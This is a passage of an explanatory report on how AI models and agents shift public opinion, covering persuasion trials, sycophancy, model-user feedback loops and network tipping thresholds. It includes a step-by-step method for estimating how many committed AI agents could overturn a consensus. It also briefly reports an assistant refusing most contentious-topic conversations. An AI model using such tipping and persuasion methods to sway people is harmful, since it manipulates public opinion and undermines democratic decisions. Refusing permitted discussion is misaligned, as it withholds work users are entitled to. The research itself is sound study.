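Conversations have similar effects. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) gave 299 American Democrats and Republicans a version of GPT-3.5 with hidden liberal, conservative or neutral instructions. Participants first used it to learn about obscure topics, such as covenant marriage, which is harder to dissolve than ordinary marriage. Most began by asking what the topic was.

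On topics that liberals usually support, the conservative model multiplied the odds of a more conservative shift by about four among both Democrats and Republicans, compared with the neutral model. On topics that conservatives usually support, the liberal model moved both parties towards the liberal side, but the conservative model moved only Democrats significantly, perhaps because Republicans already agreed with it.

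In a second task, people divided a city's spare funds among education, welfare, public safety and veterans, and then discussed their budget with the model. Democrats who talked to the conservative model moved about 8% of the money from education and welfare to safety and veterans. Republicans who talked to the liberal model moved about as much in the opposite direction. About 54% of people with a biased model noticed the bias, but Fisher and colleagues found no sign that noticing it protected them. The sample was small, so the study could have missed a modest benefit.

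*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest trials. Nearly 77,000 British adults discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models, which was told to argue for one side. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average and moved opinion by 9.4 points on a 100-point scale. For someone who starts at 50, that is roughly a fifth of the way to full agreement. The most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions moved people by an estimated 15.9 points.

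Giving the models information about the person they were talking to added less than one point. This matters for the outside pull because a model can use much the same arguments with everyone and lose little influence.

AI can also be more persuasive than people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared newer models with human persuaders, including world-champion debaters. The models moved attitudes by about 13.9 points and the debaters by 8.3. The advantage disappeared when the researchers limited a model to human message length and speed, so the advantage probably comes from how many factual claims a model can make in a short time. On a forum where a typical contact writes two sentences about the cycle lane, a long answer from an assistant could be far more persuasive.

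### Persuasion and default leanings

In all these experiments, the researchers chose a side for the model to promote. A model's default lean is usually weaker. In the outside-pull model, promoting a chosen side can increase both $a$, because the assistant argues harder, and the distance to $c$, because the assistant takes a more extreme position. If people start at 0.5 and an assistant's default position is 0.6, the assistant moves opinion by only 0.1 even if everyone eventually adopts its position.

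Default leanings also vary a lot between models. In *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, GPT's texts were mostly neutral or ambivalent on 77 of 107 Swedish political issues. Grok had a clear tendency to agree with the proposition on 50 issues and DeepSeek on 38. (Agreeing could be either a left-wing or a right-wing answer, depending on the proposition.)

A tool can reduce bias in each text and still shift the overall balance. *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (2026) found that AI summaries were less partisan than the original articles but weakened pro-Republican stances more often than anti-Republican ones. Someone who read only the summaries would therefore see a smaller share of pro-Republican news than someone who read the articles.

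A biased AI can influence people without having a conversation with them. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025), 2,004 people looked at mock search results on debated topics. Those who saw an AI summary ended up with attitudes and policy support closer to the summary's position than those who saw none. The researchers wrote one-sided summaries for the study, so the results don't show how biased real summaries are.

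Fisher's experiment gives weak evidence of a default effect. On topics that liberals usually support, the neutral model moved people in both parties in the liberal direction. But everyone in the experiment talked to a model, so the shift may have come from learning about an unfamiliar topic.

### How long the effects last

Most of the effect of a single conversation fades. In the 2025 trials, between 36% and 42% of it remained after a month. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues found that five to ten months later, a shift of 12.9 points had shrunk to 1.9, or about 14% of its original size. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) found no fading after two weeks, but it had only about 50 participants, so it is much weaker evidence.

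Fading matters less if people keep going back to the assistant. Suppose each conversation about the cycle lane moves someone a tenth of the remaining distance to the assistant's position, and the shift fades steadily so that 40% of it is left after a month. Measured just after each conversation, the person levels off about 16% of the way there with one conversation a month, and about 37% with one a week. This calculation assumes that later conversations are as persuasive as the first, which is doubtful once someone has heard all the arguments. Still, how often people consult an assistant may matter as much as how persuasive it is.

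Few people will discuss a cycle lane with an assistant every week, but they may use a writing assistant or read AI search summaries every day. The experiments on these two uses measured only short-term effects.

### Assistants that adapt to the user

An assistant that tells people what they already think doesn't move them toward a different view. In *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025), ChatGPT's answers tended to match the political views it could infer from a user's earlier messages and settings. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) tested six deployed systems with scripted users who differed only in a randomly assigned political identity. The political bias of the answers changed with the user's identity, but not always toward the user's views. Claude refused to engage with most users on contentious topics, and it engaged more with conservatives but didn't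 adopt their views.

Suppose an assistant's answer gives weight $h$ to the user's own view and $1-h$ to the default position. Its pull then falls from $a$ to $a(1-h)$, which is zero only if the assistant mirrors the user completely. If $h$ is 80%, a pull of 5% becomes 1%. People with a 5% attachment to their first views then move a sixth of the way to the default position instead of half.

A flattering assistant may also influence people more than it seems to. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) found that an ordinary assistant measurably flattered people and supported their initial leaning, yet talking to it made their decisions less extreme in the direction of that leaning. An assistant can apparently agree with people in tone and still move them towards the middle.

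### Choosing a congenial model

People may also choose models that share their politics. When participants in *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (2026) could choose between a left-leaning and a right-leaning chatbot, 88.8% of liberals and 75.4% of moderates chose the left-leaning one, while 64.2% of conservatives chose the right-leaning one. At these rates, two thirds of a population with equal numbers of each group would use the left-leaning chatbot.

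Out and colleagues analysed two sources that lean equally far in opposite directions. The shift in average opinion is proportional to the difference between their shares of the audience, so a split of two thirds to one third produces a third of the shift that one source with the whole audience would. If the audience is evenly divided, the average doesn't move, but each half moves towards its own source. Letting people choose between sources therefore makes it harder for AI to create a consensus but easier for it to divide them.

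Sorting among real models seems weaker than in that experiment. *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues, 2026) draws on an experiment in which 1,884 Americans chose between four AI systems. Republicans were more likely to choose Grok and Democrats to choose Claude. The gap between the parties was about 10 percentage points at first and 20 in a later task that paid for accurate answers. If the main models lean the same way on a question, choosing between them offers little protection.

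### Feedback between people and models

So far, the assistant's position has stayed fixed. Developers train new versions partly on what people write and which answers they prefer, so users can influence the model too. Suppose it moves a fraction $g$ of the way to its users' average opinion each round, and the users have no attachment to their first views. People who start at 0 then meet the model at

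$$x^* = \frac{a}{a+g}\,c$$

Learning from users thus limits the model's influence in the same way as attachment does. If people and the model move toward each other equally fast, they end up halfway between their starting positions. Out and colleagues found an even larger difference for a source that updates its opinion like any other member of the network. In a network of 1,000 people, a source that starts 20% above the average opinion can raise that average by at most 0.12%. A deployed model is much closer to a fixed source, because arguing with it doesn't normally change its answers to other people until the next round of training.

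Feedback is more dangerous if training exaggerates what users think. Suppose the average opinion is 0.5 and people move halfway to the model's position in each period. A model fixed at 0.55 can't move the average past 0.55. But if each new version is 10% above the latest average, the average passes 0.9 in the 13th period. Opinion becomes extreme in this way in Out and colleagues' analysis of repeated periods.

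The feedback loop between people and an AI model can preserve a mistake even without exaggerating it, because once they agree, neither corrects the other. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) uses a Bayesian model to describe how a population can settle on a false belief this way. It also reports evidence from real use that the loop reinforces users' beliefs.

Experiments have tested each half of the human–AI feedback loop separately. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, people judged whether sets of faces looked more sad or more happy, then saw a biased algorithm's answer. They changed their answer about 33% of the time when the algorithm's differed and 0.3% of the time when it matched. Their judgements also became more biased.

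Törnberg and colleagues tested the opposite effect, that of users on models. They trained pairs of copies of the same model on simulated feedback, one copy with an audience of 90% Democrats and 10% Republicans and the other with the reverse. On 160 new questions that divide the parties, the two copies of a small Qwen model gave different answers 41% of the time, compared with 21% for GPT-OSS and 12% for Mistral. In all 15 pairs, the differences followed the politics of the audience on average. The experiment shows that feedback can make models diverge, but it doesn't measure how far they have diverged in practice, because real audiences are much less divided.

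Törnberg and colleagues then simulated 5,000 users who chose among four models that learned from their own audiences. Small initial differences between the models grew only if users cared enough about politics and the models responded strongly enough to feedback. Shuffling the feedback between models largely eliminated the effect. In a test with an even smaller Qwen model, replacing each audience's feedback with feedback from the whole population reduced the share of different answers from 32% to 4%.

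In a mixed network, models that learn from separate audiences may pull groups of people apart. If the models instead learn from everyone, they stay alike, and any bias they keep pulls the whole population in one direction.

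## How network structure changes the threshold

Most of the critical masses above come from groups in which any two members are equally likely to meet. On a real forum, people read some accounts every day and others never. The same number of AI agents may therefore tip one network and have almost no effect on another, depending on who is connected to whom.

### Highly connected positions

In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) simulated the naming game on networks of 10,000 AI agents. They used tables of how often four language models choose each of two words after any history of up to five interactions, rather than querying the models at every step. Each population began in agreement on one word, and a committed group always used the other. The researchers placed this group in the most-linked positions, in the least-linked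 positions, or at random.

Links were spread very unevenly in one network, where half of the agents had four or five links and a few had up to 100. In the other network, more than four fifths had four or five. The table shows the median critical mass across models and words, next to the estimated share of all links that a group of that size has.

| Position of the committed agents | Critical mass, uneven network | Their share of links | Critical mass, nearly even network | Their share of links |
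|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most links | 2.6% | 16% | 6.4% | 13% |
| Random | 16.0% | 16% | 12.8% | 13% |
| Fewest links | 34.9% | 17% | 15.4% | 13% |

On the uneven network, a group in the best-connected positions needs a sixth as many members as a randomly placed one. But the two groups have about the same share of the links, so position seems to matter mainly because it affects how often others hear an agent. The simulation picks a link at random for each conversation, so an agent with 50 links talks ten times as often as one with five. In the cycle-lane forum, an AI account that replies in every thread has this advantage over a popular account that rarely posts.

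The number of links also matters when the committed agents are in random positions. With the model Phi-4, committed agents had to make up 28.8% of the population to replace the word that the agents preferred when everyone could meet everyone, but only 12.8% when each agent had four fixed partners. With GPT-4o the figure fell from 16.6% to 12.2%, while with Llama it rose from 23.7% to 30.7%. One likely reason for the falls is that some agents have several committed partners by chance and keep meeting them. If 15% of agents are committed and everyone has four partners, about 11% of agents have at least two committed partners. In a fully mixed population, an agent may meet several committed agents in a row, but the run soon ends.

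Agents in the naming game meet one partner at a time and don't know how many partners they have. On a social media feed, an agent may see how many of its contacts hold a view, and its response then depends on how many contacts it has. In *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, Baumann and Starnini (2026) told agents running on a small Mistral model how many of the accounts they followed had shared a political post. The agents shared the post at most 1% of the time when 2 of 10 accounts had shared it, but between 20% and 94% of the time, depending on the post, when 20 of 100 had.

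This makes it risky to measure an agent's response once and apply it to a whole network. When Baumann and Starnini ignored how many contacts each member had, they predicted that posts would take over a network with uneven numbers of contacts from almost no initial sharers. In full simulations, between 6% and 15% of the network had to share the posts initially. The error disappeared on networks where everyone had the same number of contacts, and predictions that took the number of contacts into account were accurate.

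It is unclear whether people respond as simulated agents do. Baumann and Starnini cite evidence that the share of a Skype user's contacts who had to adopt something before the user did too did not depend on how many contacts the user had. On Twitter, well-connected users were less likely to share any given message, because more messages competed for their attention. If these patterns also hold for opinions, the people with the most links may be harder to win over than simulated agents in the same positions.

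### Clustering in a small example

In a clustered network, a person's contacts are often connected to each other. Clustering can help a minority spread its view if people need to hear the view from several contacts before they adopt it, a pattern researchers call complex contagion.

Suppose 20 members of a forum sit in a circle, and each reads only the two nearest members on each side. Four of them are AI agents committed to A, and the other 16 are people who start at B. People have an adoption threshold of 50%, so a person switches to A once two of their four contacts hold it.

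If the agents sit in positions 1, 6, 11 and 16, every person reads exactly one agent, or 25% of their contacts, which is too few for anyone to ever switch. If the agents sit in positions 1 to 4, the person in position 5 reads two agents and switches. The person in position 6 then reads one agent and one convert, and switches in the next round. The same happens on the other side of the block, and after eight rounds everyone holds A. Two adjacent agents would also be enough to convert everyone.

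The result depends on the threshold. If one contact is enough to persuade people, the scattered agents win everyone over in one round, while the block needs four rounds. If people need three of their four contacts, the block fails because the person at its edge never reads more than two members at A. Even a block of eight agents would convert nobody, for the same reason. Eight agents could convert everyone if three sat together and the other five sat further round the circle, with two people between each agent and the next.

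Clustering protects the people in this last case. If people switch to A once a share $\theta$ of their contacts hold it, a group at B will stay there when every member has more than $1-\theta$ of their contacts inside the group. At a threshold of 75%, people need only a little over a quarter of their contacts to share their view, which a close-knit group easily provides. So clustering helps a minority get started when thresholds are moderate, but protects the existing view when they are high.

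### Clustering in populations of AI agents

AI agents can behave as in the circle. In *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents*, Banerjee and Moghaddas (2026) asked a small Qwen model whether it accepted a forecast of the next day's temperature in Boston, and told it how many of its ten peers had accepted the forecast. The model's probability of accepting rose with this number along an S-shaped curve. For a plausible forecast, the probability passed one half at three accepting peers if the peers were experts, but only at more than nine if they were unreliable.

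The researchers then placed 30 agents on clustered and random networks with the same number of links. Moderately plausible forecasts reached 67% of the agents on clustered networks and 43% on random ones. With a Mistral model, the figures were 83% and 65%. Banerjee and Moghaddas note that others have found this advantage for clustered networks only when adoption is very unlikely without reinforcement from several contacts and very likely with it.

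Nobody in these simulations defended a rival forecast, because the prompt described the remaining peers as not having weighed in. The experiment therefore couldn't detect how clustering protects an established claim, only how it helps a new one spread.

The naming game provides some evidence that network structure can help rival conventions survive. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2026), in *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus*, put 16 agents on eight networks in which every agent had three partners. More rival conventions survived on the clustered or centralized networks than on the others. Agents that linked different parts of a network coordinated less successfully than agents in close-knit neighbourhoods, presumably because their partners used different letters. A longer memory made the centralized networks settle sooner, but into lasting disagreement.

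Fixed partners can also preserve local agreements even in networks with little clustering. When Passaro and colleagues reshuffled all partners before every interaction on the uneven network, consensus typically came 14% sooner, and 45% sooner in the ten slowest cases. But for one pair of words, "young" and "old", Llama agents reached consensus only if each had a few fixed partners. When everyone could meet everyone, or when partners changed constantly, populations of 1,000 or more remained divided indefinitely.

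A change can also outlast the agents that caused it. Banerjee and Moghaddas gradually increased the share of agents that permanently accepted a forecast, then reduced it to zero. Once the forecast had won, all the agents still accepted it after the permanent believers were gone. This is called hysteresis, which means that the network's state depends on its history as well as on the current pressure. The gap between the pressure needed to establish a forecast and the pressure needed to maintain it was largest for the least plausible forecasts. People in the memory model also stay at A after the agents leave, but a real forum would usually still have someone arguing for B.

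### Links between communities

Many forums consist of communities that talk mostly among themselves. If AI agents win over one community, it can act like a committed minority for neighbouring communities, provided they hear enough from it.

Suppose a large forum has two equal communities, and 10% of all its members are committed to A. If everyone mixes, this is below the 11.1% that it takes when people follow the majority of the last three positions they heard. But suppose all the agents are in the first community, where they make up 20%. Let $w$ be the share of what each person hears that comes from the other community. If $a_1$ and $a_2$ are the shares of A in what each community says, its people hear A with these shares:

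$$r_1 = (1-w)\,a_1 + w\,a_2 \qquad\qquad r_2 = (1-w)\,a_2 + w\,a_1$$

The equations are $a_1 = 0.2 + 0.8\,\Phi(r_1)$ and $a_2 = \Phi(r_2)$, where $\Phi$ is the response function from the memory model. Solving them with all the people initially holding B gives the following results.

| Heard from the other community | People at A in the agents' community | People at A in the other community |
|---|---|---|
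| 5% | 99% | 1% |
| 15% | 100% | 100% |
| 30% | 12% | 4% |
| 50% (fully mixed) | 7% | 7% |

With few links between the communities, the agents win their own community and the change stops there. With many links, people in the agents' community hear so much support for B from outside that they never switch. The agents win the whole forum only if about 12% to 18% of what people hear comes from the other community. The exact range depends on the memory rule, but the pattern is more general. Reducing contact between communities can contain a change, but it can also help start one by giving a minority a small community where it is strong enough to do so.

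### Separating people from AI agents

AI agents that post mostly to each other have a small effective share, even if there are many of them. *The strength of weak bots* (Keijzer and Mäs, 2021) cites findings that automated accounts on social media tend to have many links to each other but few to human users.

The same separation can help the agents hold their position. When the conformist agents described earlier (with $\beta = 3$ and a lean of 0.4 towards A) start at A and everyone else says B, they eventually give way if half of what they read comes from other agents. If 60% does, they keep choosing A about 97% of the time, because they mostly read other agents with the same lean.

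The risk from a shared AI bias therefore depends separately on what agents read and who reads them. People are safest if the agents read people but people rarely read the agents. The danger is greatest when agents mostly read each other but post where people read them. This would include agents that confer in a private channel before they post on the forum, even if each would change its position in an open discussion.

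### Uneven placement in a voting game

The best experiment on placement among people is in *Information gerrymandering and undemocratic decisions* (Stewart, Mosleh and colleagues, 2019). In it, 2,520 people played in games of 24, divided into two equal parties. For four minutes, players could change how they intended to vote while they watched a poll of some of the other players. Players earned the most if their own party won more than 60% of the final vote, less if the other party did, and nothing if neither did.

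Every player appeared in the same number of polls, so all players had equal influence. But a party's success still depended on how its members were spread across the polls. If its members fill 24 places in polls of six, they can take every place in four polls or hold a 4–2 majority in six. The party persuades more people with the second arrangement, because extra members are wasted in a poll that already shows it winning.

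When the researchers arranged the polls in one party's favour, that party received 57% of the vote on average and up to 67%. A party with six well-placed bots that always voted for it received 53% on average and up to 63%, but it did not win significantly more often. When both parties had well-placed bots, every game ended in deadlock.

The six bots made up a quarter of the players, the share that was enough to replace a name in Centola's experiment, but they shifted this vote by only about three percentage points. The players had only four minutes and a financial reason to stay loyal to their party. None of the games had bots in random positions, so some of the shift may come from the bots' persistence rather than their placement. The deadlocks suggest that if agents from rival companies had opposite biases on a forum, people might keep their views but become unable to agree.

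### Simulated bots among people

A widely reported simulation by Ross and colleagues at the University of Duisburg-Essen gives a much lower threshold. They found that bots making up 2% to 4% of a network could be enough to tip the opinion climate in two cases out of three, depending on the bots' position and the network's density. The simulated network had 1,000 virtual participants, split evenly between two opinions at the start (The Star, *How social bots tip the scales in public debate on social media*, 2019).

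That even split largely explains the low figure, since a few bots can decide a contest that is already close. The model also draws on the "spiral of silence", the theory that people keep quiet when they think they are in the minority. Bots that make one side look slightly larger can silence the other side, which makes the first look larger still. This changes what people say, but those who go quiet may keep their opinions. The 2% to 4% therefore applies to public positions on an open question, such as a new cycle lane, and not to overturning a consensus.

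Keijzer and Mäs found in simulations that a bot can spread its belief further if it posts less and has fewer contacts. They simulated 144 people in a ring, each with 12 neighbours and three beliefs, and added one bot with a belief that nobody else held. In their model, the probability that someone adopts a belief from another member equals the share of beliefs the two already have in common, so people with nothing in common never influence each other.

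An active bot quickly makes its contacts so much like itself that they have too little in common with their friends to persuade them. A quieter bot changes its contacts more slowly, so they can still pass its belief on to their friends. For a bot that sent 15% of all messages, raising its contacts from 5% to 95% of the population reduced the share of people who ended up with its belief from about 84% to 77%.

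This result depends on the rule that people ignore those who are unlike them. The same rule explains why a large group of radicals could win over fewer people than a small one in Hegselmann's simulations. The result also depends on one contact being enough to pass on a belief, which is why clustering hampered the bot but helped the agents in the circle. The people started with random beliefs, so the bot had no consensus to overturn. But the mechanism is plausible for politics, where someone who suddenly sounds like an AI agent may lose their friends' trust.

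In *Information Pollution by Social Bots*, a 2019 simulation of accounts with limited attention, bots lowered the quality of the information in circulation more by targeting random users than by targeting those with the most links. Reaching a large enough part of the network lowered quality more than making posts attention-grabbing did.

Agents can also make up for a poor position by moving around. Shymanski and Sen, in *Effects of Network Topology, Mobility, Interaction, and Memory on Tipping Points*, simulated people who adopt the opinion their neighbours have recently expressed most often, and let committed agents swap places with their neighbours. An AI agent that joins a different thread every day is mobile in this sense. The critical mass fell as the agents moved more often, then levelled off. The results were almost the same on a grid as on a network with some long-range links. This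 doesn't contradict the results on placement, because neither network had very well-connected members and the agents always started evenly spread.

### Does structure matter for AI agents?

*Network Topology Does Not Matter* appears to contradict Passaro and colleagues. Across 73,080 exchanges, it measured how eight small open models revise their belief in a claim after hearing a peer's estimate, then used the results to simulate networks of 10,000 agents. Network connectivity explained essentially none of the variation in the average final belief. That average depended much more on the model's drift, its tendency to raise or lower its estimate regardless of what its peers believe. In small groups of real agents, changing the network moved the final belief in false claims by at most 11 percentage points, while changing the model moved it by up to 82.

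The two studies differ in almost every part of their design.

| | Passaro and colleagues | *Network Topology Does Not Matter* |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Choose the same word as a partner, for a reward | Estimate the probability that a claim is true |
| Models | GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B, QwQ-32B and Phi-4 | Eight models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters |
| Start | Full agreement on the other word | Average belief of 30%, 50% or 70% |
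| Committed agents | As many as it takes, in chosen positions | Up to 10%, with no test of different positions |
| Main outcome | Share needed to overturn the agreement | Average final belief |

Passaro and colleagues found that, without committed agents, the same word usually won on every network in 40 of the 42 combinations of model and word pair that always reached consensus. Both exceptions involved GPT-4o. In one, "she" nearly always beat "he" when every agent could meet every other, but "he" usually won when each agent had four partners. So the model usually determines which word wins, while the network affects how fast the agents reach consensus and how many committed agents it takes to change the outcome.

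The findings on committed agents conflict less than they seem to. In *Network Topology Does Not Matter*, committed agents placed at random in 10% of positions moved the average belief by at most 15 percentage points, but greatly reduced how often populations reached agreement, from 91% of runs to 17% with one Qwen model. That 10% share is below the median critical mass on both of Passaro's networks in the first table, so it would usually fail to tip opinion there too.

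Part of that reduction may come from how agreement was measured. A run counted as agreement if the standard deviation of beliefs was below 0.12. Suppose 10% of agents are committed to 0.95 and all the others settle on 0.2. If the measure includes the committed agents, the standard deviation is 0.3 × 0.75, or about 0.23, and the run counts as a failure to agree even though the others all agree.

The type of answer agents give probably explains the difference better than model size does. Banerjee and Moghaddas's agents had to accept or decline, which produces a threshold. Agents that give a probability can move gradually, as under the averaging rules, where structure affects only how long committed agents take to win. Model size is a poor explanation because Banerjee and Moghaddas used two of the same small models, Qwen2.5-3B and Mistral-7B, and clustering still clearly affected how far a forecast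 spread.

Algebraic connectivity, the main measure in *Network Topology Does Not Matter*, indicates how quickly averaging would bring a network to agreement. It doesn't measure which agents are committed or how many links they have, which is what Passaro and colleagues varied. The title's claim is therefore too broad, but a study that looks only at links could still miss a large effect from drift. Rewording the peers' messages, with everything else the same, moved the average final belief by up to 85 percentage points. It is unknown whether a committed 20% or 30% of agents in the best-connected positions could overcome a drift that strong.

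## Estimating how near a network is to tipping

In Passaro and colleagues' simulations, committed agents' influence was roughly proportional to how often others heard them. An estimate for a real network should therefore start from what people see, which depends only partly on the number of AI accounts.

### The effective share

Suppose AI agents hold a share $p$ of a network's accounts. People see each agent $v$ times as often as they see a typical person, and give its messages $w$ times as much weight. If each person contributes one unit of influence, each agent contributes $vw$ units, and the agents' effective share is

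$$E = \frac{pvw}{pvw + 1 - p}$$

If agents hold 5% of the accounts, with $v = 5$ and $w = 1$, their effective share is 0.25 / 1.20, or about 21%. If people give agents half the weight, it falls to about 12%. Since $v$ and $w$ affect the share only through their product $vw$, showing people half as many of the agents' posts has the same effect as halving the weight people give agents.

Turning the formula round gives the share of accounts that agents need in order to reach a given critical mass, if all of them are committed to the same position:

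| Critical mass | $vw = 0.5$ | $vw = 1$ | $vw = 2.5$ | $vw = 5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18% | 10% | 4% | 2% |
| 25% | 40% | 25% | 12% | 6% |
| 40% | 57% | 40% | 21% | 12% |

Measuring the share $s$ of the posts people see that come from agents is often easier than measuring $p$ and $v$ separately. The effective share is then $sw/(sw + 1 - s)$.

### A procedure

1. Choose one question. Note which position most people hold and which one the agents lean towards. If these are the same, the agents have nothing to overturn.
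2. Estimate the effective share $E$ among the people whose opinion matters.
3. Multiply it by $c$, the share of agents that favour the other position and keep to it when people disagree.
4. Choose a model that fits how people respond to this kind of question, and include any people who would never change their minds.
5. Compare $cE$ with the model's critical mass. If the model has none, calculate how far opinion would shift.
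6. Repeat with low and high values for each input.

Anyone with access to the agents' model can estimate $c$ by giving 100 fresh copies the question in the wording and language that the forum uses, and then showing each copy several replies that disagree with it. If 80 copies choose A at first and 40 still choose it afterwards, $c$ is 0.4, or 0.8 if the agents post without reading replies. The remaining agents count as ordinary members, which is only roughly correct, because agents that follow the majority make a consensus slightly harder to overturn.

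It is tempting to subtract committed opponents from the agents' share, but this would greatly exaggerate how much they protect the consensus. Let $e = cE$, and let $b$ be the share of what people hear that comes from people committed to B. The balance equation becomes

$$r = e + (1 - e - b)\,\Phi(r)$$

If people follow the majority of the last 12 positions they heard, the critical mass is about 24% without opponents, 25.5% with 10% committed to B, and 27% with 20% committed to B. If each opponent cancelled out one committed member of the other side, the last two figures would be 34% and 44%.

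The weakest step in the procedure is treating messages as if they were people. In Centola and colleagues' naming game, everyone had about one turn per round, so confederates who made up 25% of a group also supplied about 25% of what its members heard. The experiment therefore can't show whether the share of people or the share of messages mattered. On a forum with names next to the posts, readers may notice that five posts came from one account and count them as one opinion. In that case $v$ should be 1, and agents with 5% of the accounts have an effective share of 5%, not 21%. Passaro and colleagues' results support counting messages, but their simulated agents remembered only which words they had encountered, not who had used them. It is safest to calculate the effective share both ways.

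The value of $w$ is also largely a guess. People's reluctance to copy an AI suggests a value below 1, but Chen and colleagues measured that reluctance on a five-point scale, and those ratings don't translate into a weight. Values above 1 are possible, since AI can be more persuasive than people.

### How much AI writing people see

Companies that sell AI detectors have collected most of the recent data. *Scrolling through ghosts* (Cui, 2026) covers 43 million posts that people scanned with GPTZero's browser extension while scrolling. Between July and October 2026, the detector flagged 18% of posts on five platforms as AI-written. In *AI Content Is Everywhere on Social Media, Especially LinkedIn*, Spero (2026) reports that Pangram's detector flagged 13.8% of about a million posts of more than 50 words, which users of its extension had scanned since late April.

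| Platform | Flagged as AI (Cui) | Flagged as AI (Spero) |
|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 42% | About 26%, calculated from its share of all flagged posts |
| Facebook | 25% | Not included |
| X | 13% | 10% of top-level posts |
| Reddit | About 5% | 4.4% |
| YouTube | About 5% | Not included |

The two sets of figures agree fairly well on X and Reddit but not on LinkedIn. People who install a detector may have unusual feeds, and both companies benefit from public concern about AI writing. Still, there are few alternatives. The reporter who covered Pangram's data for 404 Media had seen no other attempt to measure how popular AI-written content is. Pangram used to advertise with 404 Media.

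These figures are closer to $s$ than to $p$ because they cover posts that appeared in people's feeds. But both companies count each post once, so a post with a million readers counts as much as one with ten.

AI-written posts also don't always come from AI agents. Spero notes that people readily let AI write for them on LinkedIn, where they post under their real names. Someone who asks a chatbot to write up their opinion is still a person who can change their mind. The figures are therefore probably closer to an upper limit on agents' share of posts than to an estimate of it, although detectors also miss some AI writing.

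How much AI writing people see depends on where they look within a platform. On Reddit, Spero found that AI had written 11.6% of top-level posts and 1.9% of replies, so the share was about six times as high among top-level posts.

The share of machine-generated comments also varies by community. *Machines in the Crowd?* (La Cava, Aiello and Tagarelli, 2025) searched long comments in 51 Reddit communities from 2022 to 2024, counting only those flagged by its detector with at least 99% confidence. The monthly share peaked at 8.5% in a community for teenagers but never exceeded 1.3% in the main politics community. A 95% threshold would have doubled the overall estimate. About 2% of active users posted all the machine-generated comments, which typically made up around a fifth of those users' output. This looks more like people who sometimes use a chatbot than like full-time agents, though such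 a strict test would also miss many of an agent's comments.

*Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (Ibrahim and Zaki, 2026) compared communities that give practical advice with hobby communities, up to late 2025. The share of AI-written posts rose only two to three percentage points more in the advice communities, and the share of AI-written comments showed no extra increase. This suggests that AI has not displaced people where they ask each other for help, although it measures the difference between communities, not the total amount of AI writing.

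Outside social media, *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Chavda, 2026) found signs of AI writing or substantial AI editing on one in ten of 10,000 random webpages.

The data on accounts are much poorer. X removed 42,000 AI chatbot accounts in July 2026, according to The News International's *X removes 42,000 AI chatbot accounts, wins praise from users* (2026). That is a tiny fraction of the platform's hundreds of millions of users, and the figure doesn't show how many such accounts remain. Guesses are unreliable because people tend to overestimate how common bots are. *Чому люди бачать ботів там, де їх немає* (2026), a Ukrainian article, describes research at Indiana University on why.

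### Reach and influence

A network with many accounts can still reach almost no one. *X claims it found a Chinese bot farm* (Moon, 2026) reports that in August 2026, X said it had found a Chinese network of 200,000 bots, 200 of which focused on opposing AI data centres. X blamed Chinese bots for the backlash against data centres in the United States, but a Clemson University researcher found that most of the accounts it blamed had no engagement at all, according to *X's Chinese data centre bots had almost no audience* (Stan, 2026). People can read a post without liking or answering it, so $v$ was probably far below 1 but not necessarily zero.

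Even accounts with an audience may change little. In an older case, Eady and colleagues (2023) linked repeated surveys of the same Americans to their Twitter feeds and examined their exposure to Russian influence accounts during the 2016 election. They found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in attitudes, polarization or voting. About 1% of users accounted for 70% of the exposures, which were concentrated among people who strongly identified as Republicans. An average value of $v$ would be misleading, because the accounts were very visible to a few people, many of whom probably agreed with them already. The study is also a weak guide to current agents, which can hold long conversations and tailor their arguments to what each person says.

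La Cava and colleagues' data suggest that people don't necessarily ignore machine-generated comments. They compared the votes for machine-generated and human comments in 102 combinations of community and month. In 76 there was no consistent difference, in 25 the machine-generated comments did better, and in one they did worse. Seven of the 25 came from the teenagers' community, where much of the flagged text was repetitive and some predated ChatGPT, so it may not resemble what current agents write. Votes also don't measure how many people saw a comment. But if a typical AI comment gets about as much attention as a human one, $v$ depends mainly on how often agents post.

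### The vaping consultation

Automated responses can distort a count of opinions without changing anyone's mind. In late 2023, the British government asked the public about its plans to restrict smoking and vaping. According to *Creating a smokefree generation and tackling youth vaping consultation* (2024), the government received 118,756 responses and rejected 90,835 of them as the work of bots. Many were duplicates sent rapidly from a few internet addresses, and their data didn't match how a person would move through the form.

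In October 2026, Nason Maani and Anna Gilmore published a study of these responses in the journal *Tobacco Control*. The University of Bath's *Study documents attempt at large-scale bot interference in a public health consultation* (2026) reports that almost all the bots opposed restrictions on disposable vapes, and Bot Mutiny's *UK Disposable Vapes Consultation* (2026) gives further details of the study. If the department had counted every response, 81.3% of respondents would have appeared to oppose the restrictions, but 79.6% of the 27,921 responses it accepted supported them.

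This apparent reversal was not tipping. People filled in the form without seeing each other's answers, so the bots, which supplied 76% of the responses, had $v = 0$ and an effective share of zero. They could have influenced opinion only indirectly. If the government had published the false result, supporters of the restrictions might have concluded they were a small minority and kept quiet. The government could also have dropped the restrictions although most of the people who responded supported them. Instead, it excluded the bots, and the ban went ahead.

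It is unclear whether AI was involved. The flagged responses contained only multiple-choice answers, which a simple program could have produced, and Bot Mutiny notes that the study does not state what technology generated them. Maani and Gilmore also couldn't check the department's classification, because the department withheld the technical data. Language models could make a similar campaign much harder to detect by writing thousands of different free-text answers.

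### Three estimates

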